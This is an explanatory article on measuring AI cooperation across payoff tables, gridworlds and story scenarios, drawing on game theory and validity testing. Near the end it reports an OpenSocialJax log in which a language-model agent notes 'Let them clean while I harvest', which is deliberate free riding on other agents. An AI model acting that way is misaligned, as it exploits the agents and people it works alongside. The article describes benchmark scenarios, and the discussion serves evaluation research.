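# Do measures of AI cooperation agree across matrix games, gridworlds and natural-language scenarios?

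## What does it mean for cooperation measures to agree across levels of abstraction?

Researchers measure an AI agent's willingness to cooperate by placing it in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party can gain by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act that way. They build these dilemmas at three levels of abstraction, which differ in how much detail they include. The most abstract is the matrix game, a table of payoffs in which cooperating or defecting is a single choice. A gridworld is a simulated map of squares where the agent moves around and gathers things, so cooperation takes many steps. A natural-language scenario describes the dilemma in words, and the agent usually answers in words. At each level, researchers calculate a cooperation rate, which is the share of the agent's choices, or of its conduct over time, that they score as cooperative. Whether an agent that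 scores high at one level also scores high at the others has to be tested, and few studies have tested the same agent at more than one level.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives it the payoffs below, with the row player's points first in each cell.

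| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the payoff for mutual cooperation the reward (R = 3) and the payoff for mutual defection the punishment (P = 1). When only one player defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff (T = 4) and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff (S = 0). Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). But if both players defect, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S), and the Prisoner's Dilemma contains both. They also require that 2R > T + S (here 6 against 4), so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.

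In one-shot play, two players meet only once. In repeated play, they meet over several rounds and remember what happened, so a player can answer defection with defection, and cooperating now may benefit a player later. If both know which round is the last, the incentive to defect returns, because nobody can punish a defection in the final round. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

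Language models differ a lot in how they respond to knowing when a game will end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran ten-round cooperation games whose prompts stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. A rate averaged over ten rounds therefore mixes willingness to cooperate with foresight about the ending, so comparing it with a one-shot rate from another test is a mistake even when both tests are at the same level of abstraction.

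### One dilemma as a table, a gridworld and a story

A language model receives the payoff table of a matrix game as text. Affonso's prompts contain the rules, the payoffs written out in sentences, the history of earlier rounds and a request for a choice. The model answers with a neutral letter such as J or F, so the options' names don't reveal which one is cooperative. Even the matrix game is therefore made of words for a language model, and it differs from a natural-language scenario in having no story. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, receives no text. Its input is at most a code for what happened last round. It outputs one of two actions and receives a numerical reward.

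**The gridworld.** Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe a suite of multi-agent test environments from DeepMind that includes a walking version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents roam a map and pick up green "cooperate" or red "defect" tokens. When one agent hits another with an "interaction beam", the game compares what the two are carrying and pays them accordingly. The share of green tokens in an agent's inventory acts as its probability of cooperating. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which uses a smaller version of the same game, gives a simple case: one cooperate coin and three defect coins make a 25% probability of cooperating. Under the payoffs in the table above, an agent carrying those four coins that meets a pure cooperator earns 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.75 points, and the cooperator earns 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.75.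 (Melting Pot itself sets the temptation at 5.)

Agents in Melting Pot can see their own inventory but not their partner's, so they have to guess the partner's intentions from where it walks. The reinforcement-learning agents that Leibo and colleagues trained in gridworlds saw a 16-by-21 colour image of the squares around them and had eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam, and standing still. Their games had no tokens for cooperation. In one game, agents gathered apples and could knock each other out of play with the beam, and the researchers measured aggression by how often an agent used it.

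A language model needs somebody to translate the map into text, and the translation can reveal a lot about the game. The prompt in *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) names the game as a prisoner's dilemma, explains how the payoffs work, and states that green boxes mean "cooperate" and red ones "defect". A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn from its rewards what the colours do.

In the natural-language version, two firms draw water from the same well. Each can keep to a quota this season or pump as much as it likes. If both keep to the quota, each earns 3 million. If only one does, it earns nothing and the other earns 4 million. If both pump freely, the well runs low and each earns 1 million. A language model plays the manager of one firm and may exchange messages with the other manager before deciding. The payoffs are the same as in the table, but the story adds a neighbour, a resource that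 could run out, and ordinary expectations about how decent businesses behave. It is also harder to score. A manager who promises to keep to the quota "unless conditions change" has not clearly chosen either option, so someone has to decide how to count that answer.

"The same agent" also means different things for reinforcement-learning agents and language models. A reinforcement-learning agent starts out acting more or less at random and gradually favours whatever brought reward; Agapiou and colleagues trained each of theirs for a billion steps. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A policy learned on the payoff table cannot be used directly in the gridworld, because it has never received an image and has no action for turning left. Similarly, an agent trained on images cannot play the story about the well, because it cannot read.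 Researchers who compare these agents across levels therefore usually run the same learning method afresh in each environment. A language model is already trained before the test, very likely on plenty of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one unchanged model can play all three versions.

### Inferring a disposition from scores

Researchers hope to learn from these tests about an agent's disposition, meaning a tendency that would show in more than one situation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats cooperative dispositions separately from cooperative capabilities, and gives vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking as examples of dispositions that lead to conflict. Dispositions and capabilities are easy to confuse in gridworlds, because an agent that never brings home a green token may be unwilling to cooperate or may be bad at navigating around walls.

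Dispositions can't be observed directly. Psychologists have long had this problem with personality, and the vocabulary for dealing with it comes largely from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. The difference is one of degree. Giving a model the same payoff table twice tests reliability, rewording the table still mostly tests reliability, and moving to the story about the well comes close to testing validity. For language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists three requirements for reliability: stable answers across repeated runs, stable answers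 across prompts that mean the same, and consistency among items that target the same trait. Comparing levels depends on meeting these requirements, because if a model's matrix score swings between 0.9 and 0.5 from one run to the next, there is no stable value to compare with its gridworld score.

Researchers who compare cooperation scores across matrix games, gridworlds and natural-language scenarios are testing convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures meant to capture the same trait. Discriminant validity is the absence of strong agreement between measures meant to capture different traits. If the cooperation scores from all three levels correlate with one another, but correlate just as strongly with a score for following instructions, all three tests may be measuring obedience. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence" whose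 parts correlated less with one another than with parts of a test of mental alertness.

Campbell and Fiske also point out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that the method itself affects the scores. They call the resulting variation method variance. For example, an agent that navigates poorly might score low in every gridworld task, whatever trait the task is meant to measure. Separating the effects of trait and method requires measuring several traits with several methods in one study, as in their multitrait-multimethod design.

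AI researchers have started to use these ideas for benchmarks in general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out convergent and discriminant validity as requirements for tests of what language models can do, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both to fifty-six benchmarks.

### Equal rates, the same ranking, the same response

Cooperation measures at two levels of abstraction can agree in at least three senses, and a pair of tests can agree in one sense but not in another.

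| | Matrix game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Every model cooperates a third less in the gridworld, so the two tests disagree about every model if agreement means equal cooperation rates. But both tests rank the models in the same order, so they agree completely if agreement means the same ranking. The correlation between the columns is exactly 1 because correlation ignores differences in overall level.

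The same distinction turns up wherever people rate things. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* calls the two "absolute agreement" and "consistency": two raters may put a set of faces in the same order of attractiveness although one of them gives higher marks throughout. Which of the two matters depends on the use. A company that wants the most cooperative of the three models can pick A from either column. A regulator that demands cooperation at least half the time would pass Model B on the matrix game and fail it on the gridworld. (Three models are also very few. Two unrelated tests would put them in the same order one time in six by luck.)

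Requiring equal cooperation rates is a strict standard, partly because the rates depend on the mechanics of each environment. In Melting Pot, each agent starts with one token of each colour. If an agent trying to cooperate collects one green token and then interacts, it has two green and one red, so it counts as 67% cooperative. Collecting more green tokens raises that figure, but it never quite reaches 100%. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* starts agents with no coins, which made pure strategies easier to play. The same behaviour there would count as 100% cooperative, a gap of 33 percentage points between two gridworlds with no difference in the agent's willingness to cooperate.

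In the remaining sense, measures agree if they respond to a change in incentives in the same way, for example if raising the temptation from 4 to 5 moves cooperation in the same direction at both levels. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, defend this weaker standard in economics, where critics had doubted that laboratory findings carry over to real markets. They argue that few experimenters expect the size of a laboratory effect to carry over to other settings, only its direction. The size carries over only if the incentive's effect is linear and separable from everything else about the setting, while the direction requires only that the incentive consistently push one way and that the change of setting not reverse it.

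Models can rank in the same order in two environments even when a change in incentives affects their cooperation differently in each. Suppose that with the higher temptation the three models score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the matrix game, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the gridworld. Model A still comes first and Model C last in both. But the temptation has lowered cooperation in the matrix game and raised it in the gridworld, so anyone who used the matrix game to predict the effect of a new incentive in the gridworld would get the direction wrong.

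Measures can also agree across levels because a model cooperates by default. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six copies of a language model pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, the players lost their savings with a probability that varied from zero to one. Four of the five models tested contributed about the same amount, roughly an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where a contribution costs the giver and helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues warn that such cooperation may be a default response to the prompt rather than a stable preference. They used a single game at a single level, so their result bears only indirectly on agreement between levels. But a model that contributes its fair share by habit could cooperate at the same rate in a payoff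 table and in a story, and show the same flat response to changing incentives, without having weighed the incentives in either.

### What rests on the matrix game

Matrix games are popular because they are easy to run at scale. Affonso collected 826,990 decisions from 25 language models across 38 games, which would be much harder if each decision required a walk across a map or a reader to score a negotiation. The problem comes when researchers treat a rate from such a game as a description of the agent. Affonso reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and attributes "strategic personalities" to the models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas to identify "strategic fingerprints", and describes OpenAI's model as a forgiving cooperator and Google's Gemini as ruthless.

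These are claims about dispositions, but so far the evidence comes from only one level of abstraction. The differences between models in Affonso's data are far too large to be noise, and they may well reflect something lasting about how each company trains its models. But the cooperation rates are harder to compare across settings than they appear. Affonso compares them with a human rate of about 37%, which comes from one-shot games, while the models played repeated ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale of the payoffs, which makes no difference in standard game theory, changes how often language models cooperate. Replacing the payoff table with a scenario about a well and a neighbour might change it even more.

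Affonso acknowledges that whether the pattern holds in natural-language negotiation remains untested. The study's plan included versions with cover stories, but Affonso did not run them at scale. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) is one of the few attempts to study the same models in both games and working tasks.

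## When do a payoff table, a gridworld and a story pose the same dilemma?

Two cooperation scores can differ because the tests pose different dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 language models on short stories about high-stakes decisions, each with the incentives of one of six classic games. DeepSeek V3.2 made the choice that was best for both sides together in 8% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and 87% of the Chicken stories. In Chicken, the worst outcome occurs when neither player gives way. Only the incentives had changed, not the model or the level of abstraction. A gap between scores on a Prisoner's Dilemma table and a story that turns out to be Chicken is therefore no evidence that the two levels disagree.

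### Which games count as social dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues call a two-player game a social dilemma when its four payoffs meet these conditions:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a cooperator prefers a partner who cooperates to one who defects.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays better than taking turns exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

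Three well-known games meet all four, with different motives for defecting.

| | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. In Chicken, a player who expects the partner to defect scores 1 point by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so a cooperative choice may only be caution. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters need each other to catch the stag, a player who expects cooperation does best by cooperating, so a player who defects may only doubt that the partner will cooperate. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret until we know which of the three games produced it.

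Researchers also disagree about which games count as social dilemmas. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, require that each player's cooperation raise the group's total whatever the others do. The four inequalities above don't guarantee this. For example, R = 3, T = 4, P = 2.5 and S = 0 satisfy all four, but two defectors earn 5 points between them, and if one switches to cooperating the total falls to 4. An agent trying only to maximize the group's total would defect against a likely defector, and a researcher who counted cooperative choices would score it as selfish. Willis and colleagues also call a dilemma "strict" if defecting earns a player more whatever the others do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and "partial" if it earns more against only some of the others' choices, as in Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

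### Finding the payoff table inside a gridworld

A gridworld has no button marked "cooperate", so nobody can read R, S, T and P off the rules. Leibo and colleagues get around this by applying the four inequalities to whole policies. They start from a Markov game, meaning a world that moves from one state to the next depending on what the agents do. A player's payoff is the sum of the rewards it can expect over time, with later rewards counting for less:

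V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.99 by default, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one that implements cooperation and one that implements defection. R is the value V that each player gets when both use cooperative policies, and P is the value when both use defecting ones. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game qualifies if these four values satisfy the inequalities for at least one starting state. Because the sets of policies are part of the definition, whether a map qualifies can depend on how policies are sorted into them.

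The researchers estimate the four numbers by playing the policies against each other. They do this in Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam.

1. **Choose a behaviour metric.** Leibo and colleagues counted how often an agent fired its beam and divided by the time both agents were in play.
2. **Set two thresholds.** A policy below the lower one counts as cooperative and a policy above the upper one as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither set. In practice, the researchers filled the sets by training agents under different conditions. The peaceful policies came from maps where apples regrew quickly and a hit removed a rival only briefly, and the aggressive ones from maps with scarce apples and long removals.
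3. **Pair the policies.** Draw one for each player and let them play an episode of 1,000 steps. Do this for peaceful pairs, aggressive pairs and mixed pairs.
4. **Average the returns** for each kind of pair until the averages settle. The result is an empirical payoff matrix.

In an invented example, two peaceful agents collect 30 apples each, and two aggressive agents collect 12 each. When one of each kind meet, the aggressor gets 38 and its victim gets 5. Then R = 30, P = 12, T = 38 and S = 5, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma with greed (T − R) of 8 and fear (P − S) of 7.

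Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Fear was present because two aggressive agents tend to take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressor gets none. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are close by when one catches the prey. The same procedure produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chickens and Stag Hunts, depending on the bonus for hunting together and how close the wolves had to be to earn it. A report that an agent cooperated in Wolfpack therefore needs to include the settings, because they determine which dilemma the agent faced.

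An empirical matrix also depends on the agents' skill. If the aggressive agents in Gathering aimed badly, T would drop and the greed might disappear. A matrix estimated with small reinforcement-learning agents may therefore be wrong for a language model on the same map.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the incentives with a language model instead. It extended two well-known gridworlds, one in which agents harvest a shared stock of apples and one in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Five copies of GPT-6-Luna played together. The researchers created the two kinds of policy by telling cooperators in the prompt that they cared about the whole group, and defectors that they cared only about their own score. Teams had from zero to five cooperators.

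With more than two players, a Schelling diagram replaces the payoff table. It plots the return from cooperating and the return from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. In the harvesting game, OpenHarvest, defecting had the higher return however many others cooperated, so both greed and fear were present. In the cleaning game, OpenCleanup, there was greed but no fear. A lone cleaner among four defectors had a higher return than a player in a group of five defectors, because without a cleaner there were hardly any apples. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier suite of gridworlds for reinforcement-learning agents, also uses Schelling diagrams to verify that its environments are dilemmas.

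The two-player game closest to OpenCleanup is thus Chicken. Comparing a model's cleaning record in OpenCleanup with its score on a Prisoner's Dilemma table would repeat the mismatch that moved DeepSeek's score from 8% to 87%. But the curves come from one model and only three runs per team, and a model that was better at cleaning might face different curves.

Researchers could also use empirical matrices to build matched tests, by measuring the four payoffs in the gridworld with the agents they mean to study and then putting those numbers into a table and a story. Leibo and colleagues' measurements help to define a fair comparison, but they didn't make that comparison, because none of their agents played the resulting tables.

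### How strong is the temptation?

Two games can satisfy the same inequalities and still differ in how hard they make it to cooperate. Willis and colleagues measure this with the self-interest level, s*. Suppose all players sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n players, player i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other players' rewards).

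The smaller the share s of their own rewards that players keep, the more each player gains from the others' success. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperation is still each player's best choice, whatever the others do. A high s* means that a little concern for others is enough to make cooperation the best choice.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the calculation goes like this:

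- **The partner cooperates.** Cooperating gives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3. Defecting gives 4s + 0(1 − s) = 4s. Cooperating is better as long as 4s < 3, that is, s < 0.75.
- **The partner defects.** Cooperating gives 0s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 4s. Defecting gives 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1. Cooperating is better as long as 4 − 4s > 1, which again means s < 0.75.

So s* = 0.75. At exactly that value the player is indifferent, and just below it cooperation wins.

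The same arithmetic shows that two games called a Prisoner's Dilemma can differ in strength. Agapiou and colleagues use a temptation of 5 in Melting Pot, so a player facing a cooperator compares 3 with 5s, and s* drops to 0.6. This makes the dilemma noticeably harsher. Games with the same s* can also differ. The Chicken and the Stag Hunt in the table above both have s* = 2/3, but players defect out of greed in Chicken and out of fear in the Stag Hunt. Two games are therefore a good match only if players have the same motives for defecting and the values of s* are similar.

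Adding a constant to all the payoffs or multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't change s*. But the scale of the payoffs does affect how language models behave, and in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* the effect varied by model and by the language of the prompt. For these agents, it's safest to use the same payoff numbers at every level.

The number of players also matters. In the two-player game above, a defector takes 1 point and a cooperator gives the partner 3. Willis and colleagues add a third player and have each cooperator split the same 3 points between the other two. A defector still takes 1 point, but s* falls from 0.75 to 0.6 because each player gets back a smaller share of what it gives away.

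### The self-interest level of three gridworlds

Nobody can do this algebra for a map with seven agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate s* by training reinforcement-learning agents in three Melting Pot games. They start with one agent, which learns how the environment works, and add others one at a time until the map is full. Throughout this phase, each agent keeps all of its own reward, so it has every incentive to be selfish. The researchers then lower s in steps and continue training at each step, with 9,000 episodes per stage and five independent runs.

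Finally, they use Dunnett's test, which compares several sets of results with one reference set, to find the largest s at which the agents' total reward is not significantly worse than the best total at any s. Starting from selfish agents makes cooperation harder to reach, so if they still end up cooperating, it's reasonable to think that selfishness is no longer a stable outcome.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. With two to four agents, the orchard survived in all five runs. With five or more, the agents ate everything and the harvest collapsed, since each agent bore a smaller share of the future loss. The group's reward was only 295 at s = 0.33 but 540 at s = 0.29. Willis and colleagues conclude that s* is at least 0.29 and below 0.33.

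In Clean Up, seven agents eat apples that grow only while the river is clean enough. The total was 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, so s* is between 0.25 and 0.29.

These values are much smaller than the 0.75 of the two-player table, mostly because these games have more players. The table below therefore shows, for each game so far, how much an agent's own reward counts relative to one other agent's. Willis and colleagues used the same comparison to choose the values of s to test.

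| | Players | s* | Own reward to one other player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 to 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 5 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Three-player version of the T = 4 game | 3 | 0.60 | 3 to 1 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5–3 to 1 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2–2.5 to 1 |

By this measure, Commons Harvest is only slightly harsher than the T = 4 table, and both gridworlds are milder than Melting Pot's two-player matrix. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because they come from one learning algorithm and five runs.

 

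Agents that had never learned selfish habits also came to cooperate at a somewhat higher s, though more slowly, so the threshold depends partly on how agents behave when training starts.

Willis and colleagues tested whether the games were dilemmas by running every mix of cooperative and selfish policies for 225 episodes and plotting the results as Schelling diagrams. Commons Harvest was clearly a dilemma, because each extra cooperator raised the group's total reward, yet each agent earned more by defecting whatever the others did. Clean Up was one too. Its total reward jumped when a second agent cooperated, because one cleaner can't keep up with the pollution.

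The game Externality Mushrooms failed as a social dilemma. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 point to the eater, and a green one gives 2 points shared among everybody, so red looks like the selfish choice. But even a purely selfish agent does best by eating green, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent profits later when the others eat the new green ones. The group's total was also highest with one defector present, which breaks the rule that cooperation must help the group, and sharing rewards brought no improvement.

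Agents that trained without a gradual increase in the number of players never discovered this and ate almost only red mushrooms, which lowered their own rewards. A researcher who scored eating red mushrooms as defection would have mistaken this failure to learn for selfishness.

### Gridworlds with a payoff table built in

The "in the Matrix" games in Melting Pot, the ones with green and red tokens, avoid much of this estimation, because the designers put a payoff table inside the gridworld. An agent with g green tokens and d red ones cooperates with probability p = g/(g + d). If its partner's probability is q, the agent receives

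3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q)

under the T = 4 table. Take one agent with p = 0.25 and another with 0.75. The first receives 0.5625 + 0 + 2.25 + 0.1875 = 3.0 points. Swapping the two probabilities gives the second agent 0.5625 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 1.0. The game pays out these averages directly and never rolls dice, so luck plays no part in the payoff.

Even here, the table the agents face differs a little from the one in the code, because Agapiou and colleagues start each agent with one token of each colour. An agent that collects five green tokens therefore cooperates with probability 6/7. If everyone collects five tokens of a single colour, the T = 5 matrix becomes R = 2.84, S = 0.59, T = 4.16 and P = 1.41. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the gain from exploiting a cooperator shrinks from 2 points to about 1.3.

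The two-player version corresponds to a repeated matrix game rather than a one-shot one. After each interaction, both agents leave the map for five steps, return with fresh inventories and start collecting again. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then end at random, and trained agents usually fit in more than 50 interactions. The eight-player version is a poor match for a repeated matrix game because agents can also choose whom to interact with. The match also depends on small details of the rules. In the suite's first release, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the winner of an interaction kept its inventory, so an earlier choice could carry over into the next round.

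Scarcity is harder to match. A payoff table always offers both options, but tokens can run out, so an agent can end up looking cooperative because only "cooperate" tokens are left to collect. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan and colleagues trained agents to influence how their partners learn. Early on, these agents took nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, and left their partners mostly with "cooperate" coins. The partners' inventories therefore looked cooperative before the partners had learned to prefer cooperating.

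### Writing a story with a given payoff structure

An author can state a story's payoffs outright, as with the two firms that share a well and earn 3 million each if both keep to their quotas. An author can also imply the payoffs by describing consequences that any reader would rank in the intended order. Either way, it makes sense to use comprehension questions to check that readers see the intended incentives.

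Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tried to produce such stories in bulk. They found numerical payoffs awkward for writers and worked from preferences instead. A story counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma if it has three properties:

- Both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- Each party prefers to defect, whatever the other does.
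- Whatever one party gains by defecting comes at the other's expense.

Writers had to justify each property in a separate field. For the well, they would explain why both firms suffer if both pump freely, why each firm is still better off pumping, and how one firm's extra pumping lowers its neighbour's supply. Two further fields gave one reason the parties would never meet again and one reason they would. These let the researchers switch between a one-shot and a repeated version without changing the rest of the story.

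Together, the three properties imply T > R > P > S. They don't guarantee 2R > T + S, which depends on the amounts. With T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the order is correct, but two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. We also can't calculate s* from the order alone. A story that only implies its payoffs can therefore pose the same kind of dilemma as a table, but we can't tell how strong that dilemma is.

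Writing these stories was difficult. Paid writers produced 80 Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of them, even after several rounds of improving the instructions. Many were Chicken or the Stag Hunt instead. The researchers also had text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, write 400. Three hired checkers answered yes/no questions about each one, such as whether the explanation of the incentive to defect made sense, and at least two of the three found fault with 264. When the researchers answered the same questions for a sample of 20 stories, they disagreed with the checkers on 85% of the sample. So even the stories that passed were often not Prisoner's Dilemmas.

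The checkers were people, and the models under test were never asked the questions. Chan and colleagues found no significant change in the models' choices between the one-shot and repeated versions, which could mean either that the models gave the future no weight or that they hadn't understood the sentence about it. A direct check would be to ask the model what its firm earns if it keeps to the quota and the neighbour doesn't, and to analyse wrong answers separately.

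Newer models write much better dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 1,816 stories, each with a target game and a full set of numerical payoffs. GPT-5.1 also graded the stories for realism and correct structure, and 84.5% passed. Of those, 99.7% had payoffs that met the target game's ordering conditions, according to a mechanical check. Two people then sorted 30 stories into the six games without seeing any numbers, and agreed with each other on 26.

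That is a big improvement on 2023, but the checks cover less than they seem to. The mechanical check tests the numbers GPT-5.1 attached to a story, not its text. Agreement between the human readers is encouraging, but two readers can agree on the wrong game, and 30 stories is a small sample.

Cobben and colleagues had both a story and numerical payoffs for every dilemma, so they could show the same models the story alone, the story with its payoffs, and the payoffs alone. This directly tests whether the same agents choose alike at two levels of abstraction. Many of the models chose differently depending on the version.

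### What still differs after matching

Equal payoffs don't make cooperation equally easy to carry out. Both choices take the same effort in a payoff table, but one can take more skill in a gridworld. Leibo and colleagues point out that Gathering and Wolfpack can have the same Prisoner's Dilemma matrix and still differ in which choice is harder. An aggressor in Gathering has to hit a moving rival with its beam, while peaceful picking takes little coordination. Cooperating is harder in Wolfpack because the wolves must find or wait for each other before the catch. An agent that is bad at coordinating its actions would therefore look cooperative in Gathering and selfish in Wolfpack.

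Players also have different information in a matrix game than in a gridworld. In a matrix game, they choose at the same time and know all the payoffs. In a gridworld, each player sees part of the map and can watch what the other is starting to do. Sometimes this gives them too much information. In CoinGame, a popular gridworld version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets a point for taking any coin, but its partner loses two points if the coin is the partner's colour. Khan and colleagues noticed that the players' positions often reveal who has just defected, so an agent with no memory can retaliate. In a repeated matrix game, the same agent could retaliate only if it were shown the previous round.

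In OpenSocialJax the rules are hidden, so agents have to experiment to find out which pairs of tools clean the river. This complicates scoring. In one log, a GPT-6-Sol agent cleaned nothing in its first two attempts at the map. In the first, it fired eight times while testing tools but cleared no waste. After the second, it wrote a note to itself about the other agents: "Let them clean while I harvest." The count of cleaned squares is zero for both attempts, but only the note is good evidence of free riding.

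The games also measure degrees of cooperation differently. A rate of 60% in a repeated matrix game means the agent cooperated fully in six rounds out of ten. In an "in the Matrix" game, it may mean the agent carried 60% green tokens into every encounter. Gathering has no natural percentage, only a frequency of beam shots and a threshold that the researchers picked.

Stories add values that the payoffs leave out. In one Prisoner's Dilemma from *GT-HarmBench*, the model plays a defence minister who must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The payoffs cover only the two rival states, so a model that accepts the limits may be cooperating with the rival, or it may object to machines that kill without human confirmation.

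The bias can also go the other way. Two shops that secretly agree to keep prices high face a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, and a model that refuses to fix prices would count as a defector. To separate cooperation from such concerns, researchers could write several stories for each payoff table, including some in which cooperating harms outsiders.

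## How can a multitrait-multimethod design separate cooperativeness from the form of the test?

A correlation between scores on two tests is hard to interpret, even when both tests pose the same dilemma. Suppose the models that cooperate most in a payoff table also keep to the quota most often in the story about the well, with a correlation of 0.5. Those models may be more cooperative, or they may just be better at guessing what the prompt's writer wants, which could raise both scores. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because a model that is willing to cooperate can still score low in a gridworld if it navigates poorly. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design deals with this problem by correlating every score with every other, across at least two traits and two methods.

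One of their examples comes from a 1937 study by Anderson, who measured hunger and thirst in rats with two kinds of apparatus, an obstruction box and an activity wheel. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). But hunger in the wheel and hunger in the box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel probably measured mainly how much a rat likes to run. Anderson could not have noticed this by testing only hunger or using only the wheel.

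### Nine tests and four criteria

A study of this kind might measure language models' cooperativeness, risk aversion and instruction-following, each in a payoff table, a gridworld and a story. It would include risk aversion because caution can look like cooperation in Chicken and like defection in the Stag Hunt, and instruction-following because a model may cooperate only when it treats the prompt as a hint to do so.

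| | Matrix game | Gridworld | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperativeness** | Share of cooperative choices in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of green tokens carried into each encounter | Share of seasons in which the manager keeps to the quota |
| **Risk aversion** | Choosing 2 points for certain over a coin flip for 0 or 5 | Taking a long safe path instead of a short one past pits | Preferring a fixed-price contract to one that depends on rainfall |
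| **Instruction-following** | Picking the option listed second in every third round, as told | Visiting three coloured squares in the order given | Keeping each message under 40 words, as told |

The nine scores produce 36 correlations. Campbell and Fiske judge them by four criteria:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
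2. These same-trait correlations are higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. If cooperativeness goes with instruction-following more than with risk aversion in the payoff table, it does so in the story too.

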